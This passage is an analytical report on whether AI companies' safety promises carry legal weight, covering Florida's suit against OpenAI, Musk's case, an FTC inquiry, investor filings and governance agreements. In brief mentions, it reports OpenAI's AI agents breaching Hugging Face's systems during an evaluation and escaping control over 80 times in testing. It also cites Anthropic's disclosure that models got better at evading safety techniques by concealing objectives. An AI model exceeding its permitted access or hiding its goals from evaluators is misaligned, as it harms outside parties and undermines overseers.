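Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Four of the ten counts rely on the state's consumer protection law, and the others include negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. In the deception count, the state accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe and adequately tested. The table lists five statements that the Florida Attorney General disputes, some only as background.

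| What OpenAI said | Florida's answer | Could a court test it? |
|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | The free version has no age check, and parents receive alerts only if they link accounts | Partly, because "by default" implies that protections apply without any action by parents |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI put products and revenue first | Probably not |
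| ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing | OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week instead of months | Only if Florida can point to a statement about how much testing OpenAI does |
| A safety team would receive 20% of OpenAI's computing power | The team received 1% to 2%, mostly on old hardware | Yes |
| GPT-5 is like having a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | In one study, about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news had errors | Probably not |

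The 20% pledge is the easiest of these to disprove, but Florida's complaint mentions it only as background, relying on interviews in the New Yorker, and does not list it among the deceptive statements. In consumer law, who a promise was made to can matter more than how precise it is. The pledge may have been a poor fit for a consumer case because OpenAI made it to researchers and the public at large, and few people would have chosen ChatGPT because of it. The fraud count instead relies on a less precise statement about teenagers, which OpenAI made in its marketing to families.

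The claim about testing has a different weakness. Florida's complaint does not quote any statement to consumers about how OpenAI tests its models or for how long. Without one, Florida's evidence that OpenAI hurried supports the negligence claims better than the deception claim. Employees told reporters that the company had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe, and a member of its Preparedness team admitted the process was "not the best way to do it".

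Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but its total penalties could be much larger if a court counted each misled user as a separate violation. The maximum for 100,000 users would be $1 billion, and Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. The suit also seeks to hold Altman personally liable on every count except fraud, whereas SB 53 penalises only companies.

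OpenAI said it was "committed to getting this right" and that it had put protections in place because minors need them, according to PYMNTS's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues*. The first significant ruling in Florida's suit decided only where it should be heard. In September a federal judge found that federal courts had no jurisdiction over the state's claims, even though one of them rests on a federal children's privacy law (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)).

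On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate it is (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The injunction would also stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. As evidence, the state cites incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including the Hugging Face breach.

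Florida also uses OpenAI's support for regulation as an argument against the company. The state's lawyers wrote that the defendants had "publicly endorsed" the injunction by asking the government "to tie them to the mast". This is clever but not a very strong legal argument, because a company can favour a rule that also binds all its competitors and reasonably object to an order that binds only itself.

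### Musk v. OpenAI

The disputed promise in Elon Musk's suit was OpenAI's founding mission. When Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, it said it would work for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk donated about $44 million between 2015 and 2017, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. He argued that Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the mission and enriched themselves by building a profit-making company.

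At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit company (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026)). The jury never decided this because, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026)).

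The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as filed too late (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal (PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

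The outcome shows how hard it can be to sue over a promise that a company abandons gradually and in public. It does not show that OpenAI kept its promise, or that a founding mission is unenforceable. OpenAI created its profit-making arm in March 2019, and Musk filed this suit in August 2024. He had three years to sue and argued that the period should start when he later discovered the alleged misconduct, while OpenAI's founders said he had known of their plans all along. A plaintiff who sues at the first warning may have little harm to prove, but if the plaintiff waits until the harm is obvious, a court may decide that the period for suing began with the early warnings.

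Musk's suit failed, but the trial revealed evidence that OpenAI would not have published itself. Florida filed its complaint two weeks after the verdict and quoted some of that evidence, including Brockman's diary and a former board member's testimony about a "culture of lying".

### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in summer 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked the inquiry to scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. The FTC also planned to request information from METR, according to *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

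Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 15 October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and a spokesperson confirmed it. The FTC reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026), along with records on the risks of autonomous AI, according to The News International's 2026 article *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Later that month Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC does not appear to have accused either company of breaking the law.

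It is unclear from those requests what kind of case the FTC might bring. The agency has long treated a company's failure to follow its own privacy policy as deception, and it could apply the same reasoning to a safety framework. The FTC could use the documents on incidents to check whether a company's public description of its safeguards matched what its staff knew.

But the inquiry also covers unfair practices, which can be illegal even if the company made no promise. The FTC would have to show that a practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh it. Hugging Face was the victim of OpenAI's models rather than a consumer misled by its marketing, so an unfairness case may suit incidents like that one better than a deception case.

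A deception finding might not cost a company much at first, because the FTC usually cannot fine it for a first violation of Section 5. The FTC instead obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Such an order could make a voluntary promise binding, because the company could no longer escape the obligation by rewriting its policy.

### What did companies change after families sued?

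The clearest changes concern minors. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). It introduced parental controls the next month and later set up a council of outside experts. Character.AI went further in late 2025, while Garcia's suit was pending, when it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Giving up part of its core product is stronger evidence of pressure than adding new settings.

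These companies were also under pressure from journalists and legislators, who were paying attention to the deaths. OpenAI must have been working on some of its safeguards before the Raines sued, because parental controls take more than a month to design. The lawsuits probably affected when OpenAI released the safeguards more than its decision to develop them.

There is much less evidence that companies changed their wording. The Florida Attorney General gives one example, from the settings for ChatGPT's memory feature, which uses details from past conversations.

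| Earlier description of memory | Later description |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT becomes "more helpful as you chat" | Memory makes responses "more relevant and personalized" |

The later version describes the feature slightly more precisely and no longer claims that ChatGPT keeps getting more helpful. Neither version is about safety. A cautious lawyer might suggest this kind of edit, but the complaint does not date it or connect it to any lawsuit.

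OpenAI did not stop making safety claims either. In June 2026, nine months after the Raines sued, Florida's lawyers could still cite its statement that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default." This counts against the theory that liability makes companies say less about safety, at least where safety helps sell the product. The statement is now the basis of Florida's fraud claim, which shows the risk of advertising an improvement.

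## What do companies say about safety in filings to investors and tax authorities?

Before selling shares to the public, a company must publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so it is useful to compare the prospectus with what the company says elsewhere.

By early December 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had both published prospectuses. SpaceX's prospectus is part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 20 May. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June and published its filing on 26 October. The filing took legal effect on 18 November, and Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 the same day.

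OpenAI has not published an IPO filing. It submitted a draft confidentially in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September it ruled out a 2026 listing and cited safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). By December it also had a commercial reason to wait. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut a private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected.

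### How does securities law treat a misleading statement?

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the filing misstated a material fact or omitted one they needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Rule 10b-5 covers statements outside the filing, potentially including a safety policy on a website, but investors must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Under both provisions, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

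Every prospectus has a "risk factors" section, which warns investors about what could go wrong. Companies write these warnings because they must disclose material risks, and because investors who were clearly warned of a risk have a weaker case if they sue over it. A 1995 law also protects public companies from investor lawsuits over their forecasts if the forecasts are labeled as such and come with meaningful cautions. The law doesn't cover initial public offerings, but courts apply a similar principle of their own to forecasts in those offerings.

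A warning can mislead investors if the company describes something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed Alphabet's shareholders to sue on this basis. Alphabet had warned about possible security failures without disclosing that it had found a privacy flaw in its social network, Google+. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

Damages for a false statement in a prospectus can far exceed SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Anthropic's offering covered 980 million shares. If its prospectus contained a false statement about safety, and the shares fell to $10 below the offer price when the truth came out, buyers could in theory claim up to $9.8 billion. Anthropic could reduce this by proving that something else caused part of the fall. Investors can also sue on their own, whereas only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's rules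 on frameworks.

However, section 11 liability depends on whether the filing was accurate when it took effect. As with deception law, investors could sue over a breach that Anthropic had concealed by then, but they would struggle to sue over a promise it later withdrew publicly.

### What did Anthropic tell investors?

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its investor filing to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). In the passages Ortutay quotes, Anthropic treats a failure of its safeguards mainly as a business risk. For example, it warns that its models may develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which "could adversely affect our business".

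The filing also includes this statement: "We believe that frontier AI companies must invest in safety and alignment". It would be very hard to use against Anthropic in court because it is an opinion about what companies in general should do and doesn't specify how much they should invest. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, an opinion in such a filing is generally misleading only if the company does not hold it, if it includes a false statement of fact, or if it leaves out important facts about its basis.

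Anthropic was more specific about some dangers. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic presented this improvement as something that had already happened, and so avoided the mistake that Alphabet's shareholders had sued over. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

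The table sets three subjects from the filing beside what Anthropic or its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said elsewhere.

| Subject | To investors, October 2026 | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping safeguards adequate | AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" | Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and "would strongly consider pausing" in some cases (July 2026) |
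| Danger to humanity | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% |
| AI that improves itself | Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this, by Mowshowitz's reading | Amodei wants a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself (November 2026) |

The statements about safeguards are compatible, because Anthropic can intend to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons and still doubt that they will be enough for future models. But an investor who read only the policy might be more confident in the safeguards than one who also read the risk factors.

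On danger to humanity, Anthropic's filing differs from its public statements mostly in emphasis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". The criticism is partly fair. Anthropic was frank about how bad the outcome could be, and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share the concern. But it gave no indication of how likely the outcome is, which makes its warning much less alarming than Amodei's estimate. His figure is a personal judgement, and a lawyer would have good reason to keep such a number out of a company's formal disclosures.

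The positions on self-improving AI are harder to reconcile, although a company can want a limit on how fast every company develops it and still move quickly while no limit exists. If legislators adopted Amodei's proposal, it would slow what Mowshowitz describes as Anthropic's core business plan. It would also slow Anthropic's rivals, so Anthropic's share price could rise or fall.

Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would not adopt its other proposals for slowing down unless the whole industry did. Yet the following month, Anthropic delayed the release of its next advanced models for six weeks without waiting for its rivals, which appears to be more than it had led investors to expect. Anthropic may not have planned the delay in October, or it may have been reluctant to promise investors a costly precaution that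 they could later accuse it of failing to take. The second explanation fits the theory that liability makes companies promise less without necessarily making them do less, but one short delay is weak evidence for it.

#### Did the listing affect Anthropic's safety policy?

Concern about liability to investors may have influenced Anthropic's decision to withdraw its general pause commitment in February 2026, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. Anthropic submitted the confidential draft of its filing to sell shares a little over three months later. Companies usually spend months on such a draft, so Anthropic may already have been preparing it when it withdrew the commitment. But the reasons it gave for the withdrawal had been developing for longer, and it could have described a pause commitment accurately in a prospectus, with a warning that keeping it might be expensive.

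The listing matters more for future promises. Now that the public can trade Anthropic's shares, investors could bring a large suit if the company knowingly made a false claim that it was following its Responsible Scaling Policy. To win, they would have to show that the claim was material and that they lost money because of it. The policy therefore has some legal weight, even if Anthropic calls it voluntary.

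Investor lawsuits would be a limited form of enforcement, because they would compensate investors for their losses but not the people the policy is meant to protect. A court would not normally order the company to restore a safeguard, and shareholders have little power to demand one themselves. Anthropic warned that its structure may make it difficult for shareholders to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, explains that Elon Musk can elect a majority of the board as long as he holds most of the votes attached to one class of shares.

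### What did SpaceX tell investors about Grok?

SpaceX had to disclose harms that had already led to investigations. Its chatbot, Grok, has a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice. SpaceX described such modes as "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved" output, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. It also warned that they could lead to explicit content, misinformation and nonconsensual imagery, as Gizmodo reported. Although the description reads like advertising, the warning is an admission that companies rarely make about a product unless the law requires it.

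In April, a month before SpaceX's filing became public, Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters on a version they had reviewed. In it, the company warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools.

SpaceX also reserved more than $500 million for potential litigation losses, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-written incident database summary that links the sum to Grok. Investors can learn more from a reserve than from a warning because US accounting rules generally require a company to record a reserve when it considers a loss probable and can estimate the amount, and the reserve reduces reported profit.

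These harms are largely outside xAI's safety commitments, which mainly concern catastrophic risks. For the same reason, SB 53 would not normally cover them. Investors can therefore learn from a prospectus about safety problems that a framework may leave out, but the company has to describe those problems only if they could matter to the business.

### Annual reports and earlier lawsuits

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have been public companies for much longer, and update their risk factors in annual reports. Their reports for 2024 contain similar warnings about AI. Alphabet wrote that it might not find or fix all problems before they arose. Microsoft warned that inadequate practices by Microsoft or others could harm customers or society. Meta listed risks including harmful content, misinformation and discrimination. All three had by then agreed in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but warning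 investors that safeguards may fail does not commit a company to any particular safeguard.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) first cases over exaggerated AI claims concerned what companies used AI for, not whether the AI was safe. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. Tesla shareholders did sue over safety, accusing the company of overstating how safe and effective its self-driving technology was, but a federal judge dismissed the suit in September 2024.

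In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. The SEC said Boeing had assured the public that the aircraft was safe although it knew that part of the flight control system posed a continuing safety problem. To bring a successful claim, investors in an AI company might similarly need a fairly definite assurance of safety and internal records that contradicted it. The general warnings in a prospectus describe risks instead of giving such an assurance.

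### Why did "safely" disappear from OpenAI's tax return?

OpenAI has no public prospectus, but its nonprofit organisation has to file an annual return with the US tax authority. The return, which anyone can read, includes a description of the organisation's mission, and OpenAI has changed that description several times.

| Tax year | OpenAI's description of its goal or mission |
|---|---|
| 2020 | To advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to help the world "build safe AI technology" |
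| 2023 | To build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2024 | "To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The first two descriptions come from OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 and 2023. Fortune (2026) quoted the third from the 2024 return, which became public in November 2025, and reported that "safely" had appeared in every earlier return. The 2020 description uses "safe" instead, but both earlier descriptions mention safety and the latest does not.

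OpenAI does not appear to have publicly explained the change. It may have copied its best-known wording into the form, since the new sentence closely matches the mission in its 2018 charter of principles. That charter also includes a section on safety, so using its mission sentence would not mean that OpenAI had abandoned the subject.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed the missing word and points out that the change coincided with OpenAI's transformation into a more profit-focused business. That transformation explains the missing word less well than it explains another deletion, the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which would have been awkward for a company seeking investors.

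In the version of the article reprinted by Claims Journal (2026), Ebrahim calls the change newsworthy because OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the safety of its products. The Raines had sued three months before the return became public, so a lawyer could have suggested removing the word, though removing it would have done little to protect OpenAI because the families' claims concern how ChatGPT behaved and what the company knew, not the mission on its tax form.

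## Did promises written into contracts and charters hold?

OpenAI needed two state attorneys general not to object to its 2025 restructuring, and they used this leverage to obtain safety promises that the company cannot withdraw alone. Anthropic has put a safety purpose in its charter and given an outside trust power over its board. In 2026 it lost business with the US military because it would not drop two restrictions on how the military could use its models.

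### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its business before the restructuring, and the company's first proposal would have ended that control. California and Delaware could intervene because they supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Under pressure from both states, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter.

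The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). OpenAI's promises to California are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed that October. Delaware obtained nearly the same terms in a separate statement. These are the main ones that concern safety:

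| Subject | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, as long as it holds a special class of shares |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests |
| Power to stop a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds |
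| Independence | The committee's chair, and within a year at least one more director, serve only on the Foundation's board |
| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge |
| Reporting | The company publishes a yearly report on its mission, and senior staff are available to meet California's Attorney General every quarter |

The rule on safety decisions is stricter than ordinary Delaware law, which requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI can change the risk thresholds in its Preparedness Framework at any time, but the committee can stop a release regardless of the thresholds.

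#### Who can enforce the terms, and who can change them?

Either side can take a dispute over the California agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the public cannot sue under it. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot withdraw these promises by publishing a new version, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. The agreement sets no fine for a breach, so a judge would have to decide the remedy, most likely an order to comply.

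Some of the terms are easier to escape. The Foundation's board can give up its special shares, and with them its control. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a change in the company's mission, but the agreement gives the Attorney General no explicit veto. To stop a change, he would have to persuade OpenAI or a court before it took effect. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, notes that the special shares also let the Foundation keep control of the company's board after selling its whole 26% stake.

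The need for consent restricts California too. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition of California nonprofits called on Attorney General Rob Bonta to "revisit his agreement". Bonta cannot reopen it alone, but he made his consent conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, so he might be able to get out of the agreement if any of that proved materially false.

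### What happened in the first year?

The fullest public check comes from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement" on the company's original plan, but still contrary to the charitable mission. Ten months later, the coalition reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

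| Rating in September 2026 | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Uncertain | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Not yet due | 2 |

Even these critics did not identify a clear breach. But "presumed compliant" mostly means that they found no sign of a violation, and they had no way to check several of the commitments. For instance, nothing is public about what OpenAI and the attorneys general discuss at their meetings. The contract that gives the safety committee its approval right is also private, although California is entitled to a copy.

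The best evidence that the committee uses its power is testimony that its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026 at the trial of Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's founding mission. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more data, and that nobody had pushed back. When the deal was made, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. Kolter's testimony weakens that criticism, but it does not show that the deal made a difference, because the committee's authority dates from September 2024 and some of the delays may have come before the deal.

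The breach of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI patched before restarting its hacking evaluations three days later. The group argues that these decisions cast doubt on whether the company was considering only its mission. It is unclear whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings.

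A state would find a breach of this clause difficult to prove. The clause limits what directors may consider, but employees appear to have made these decisions. A careless decision is also not necessarily one made for investors' benefit. California would probably need board papers showing that directors had weighed the cost of a delay.

The committee may also lack the means to learn of such problems. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit can stop the company from releasing a model.

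#### Paul Christiano and the overlapping boards

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two new directors, Nubank chief executive David Vélez and BNY chief executive Robin Vince (Dina 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). They joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company, so Kolter was still the only director who served only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had until late October to add a second such director.

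On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation said Paul Christiano would join its safety committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's AI testing centre. Christiano will stay out of all the centre's model evaluations and any work it does on OpenAI.

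The appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition, which called for at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board. California's condition called for "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit) to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. OpenAI could reply that Christiano was a current director when the deadline arrived, and even its critics accept that it met the requirement. The choice of reading still matters because adding Christiano left every overlapping director in place.

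Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board as well. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". Critics worry that the same people are supposed to protect the mission and also raise the company's value. Not For Private Gain also notes that two directors, Vélez and Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

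OpenAI does not appear to have answered the complaint about overlap directly, and it did not respond when CalMatters asked in 2025 how it would protect the Foundation's independence. The closest it has come is the announcement of Christiano's appointment, in which the Foundation says its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The agreement also requires directors who serve on both boards to train yearly on their separate duties.

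A better defence of letting directors serve on both OpenAI boards is that they must put the mission first on safety whichever board they are acting for, so on paper the overlap creates no conflict over safety. Directors who serve on both also know more about the business. Whether this works in practice depends on which decisions a director treats as safety decisions, and OpenAI has not published its definition.

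The company's first annual report on its mission was due around the end of October 2026, but the company does not appear to have published it by early December.

#### Has either state enforced the agreement?

Neither state appears to have gone to court over the agreement itself. Bonta's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach names both the Foundation and the company, but the claims on the first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are unfair competition and public nuisance, not breach of contract. This choice makes sense because unfair competition law carries civil penalties and the agreement has none. Suing the Foundation is more awkward because any penalty it paid would come from charitable assets that the Attorney General is supposed to protect.

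The complaint also suggests that the agreement was a poor source of information. OpenAI had promised California regular meetings and "timely information about its operations". Yet Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If Bonta's account is right, a right to information that relied on cooperation was of little use once the company faced a possible lawsuit.

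### Anthropic's charter and its trust

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), its charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term benefit. No attorney general negotiated this purpose, and Anthropic's directors have the ordinary duty to balance it against other interests.

Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over that balance, not people whom an unsafe model might harm. The shareholders suing must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough, so the stock market listing made such a suit much easier to bring. Winning would still be hard. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and some person of ordinary, sound judgment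 would approve it. Anthropic's directors could have defended keeping the pause commitment, or withdrawing it on the company's argument that pausing alone might make the world less safe.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more practical power. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic but hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of its board. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters after the listing. Changing the charter normally takes both a board decision and a shareholder vote, so neither the founders nor the trust's appointees could easily do it alone.

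Anthropic said in 2023 that it could enforce the trust's terms, as could groups of shareholders who had held enough shares for long enough. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Investors therefore had the most power to enforce or rewrite an arrangement meant to limit their influence.

The trust does not appear to have publicly used its powers over a safety commitment. Anthropic had to consult it before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the trust could not veto the company's withdrawal of its pause commitment in February 2026. There is no public sign that it objected, though it may have influenced the new version privately. It later gained more specific powers to request an outside review and to approve certain Risk Reports. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, however, it still cannot order the company to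 hold back a model. To block a release, it would have to replace directors and wait for the new board to act.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Under the contract, the military had to follow Anthropic's published usage policy, which restricted what customers could do with Claude. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

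Anthropic accepted most military uses but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with data about citizens. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

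Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. The Pentagon threatened to cancel the contract, declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or use emergency production powers to force it to comply. Amodei refused the day before the deadline. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on US systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. It said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but it had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its safety committee reviewed that contract.

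Anthropic stood to lose much more than the $200 million. The designation also threatened its sales to other companies that supply the military, and its finance chief told a court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The company also gained from the dispute, as Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March, and their early rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one version of the designation. She found that the government was probably punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different procurement law, while it considered the case. As of April, other agencies could use Claude,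 but the Pentagon could exclude it from its contracts. Neither ruling required the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's restrictions, and Lin noted that it was free to buy from someone else.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand is some of the strongest evidence that an AI company will keep a promise at great cost. The demand was specific and had a deadline, and a rival was ready to take Anthropic's place. In the same week, Anthropic withdrew its general commitment to pause, partly because its rivals would not wait. One likely reason it kept one promise but not the other is that refusing the Pentagon put revenue at risk, while a long pause could have meant losing its position among the leading developers. Anthropic also had to answer the Pentagon by the deadline, whereas no model had yet required a decision about whether to pause.

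### What does a counterparty add?

| Promise | Who outside management can enforce it | What they can obtain | Who must agree to a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreement with California | The Attorney General | A court order, with no set fine | Both sides, to end it |
| Anthropic's public benefit purpose | Shareholders with a large enough stake | A court order, if the directors' decision was indefensible | Normally the board and shareholders |
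| Anthropic's limits on military use | Anthropic's counterparty was the Pentagon, which wanted them removed | Anthropic could sue or refuse to supply | Both sides, though the Pentagon could stop buying |
| A published safety policy | Nobody, unless a law such as SB 53 or deception law applies | Whatever that law allows | The company |

Contracts and charters give someone besides the company's managers a say in whether a promise changes. That makes it harder for the company to retreat quietly, but it helps the public only if the other party wants the promise kept. California's Attorney General has a legal duty to protect OpenAI's mission. Anthropic's restrictions were meant to limit the Pentagon, so their contract gave the Pentagon no reason to defend them. The people those restrictions protect were not parties to the contract, whereas unions signed the binding factory-safety accord in Bangladesh.

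A right to refuse consent is also easier to use than a right to sue. Anthropic could keep its restrictions by not signing a new contract. To enforce the promise about safety decisions, California would have to find out what OpenAI's directors had considered and persuade a judge that they had considered the wrong things.

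## What happened in other industries when pledges gained legal weight?

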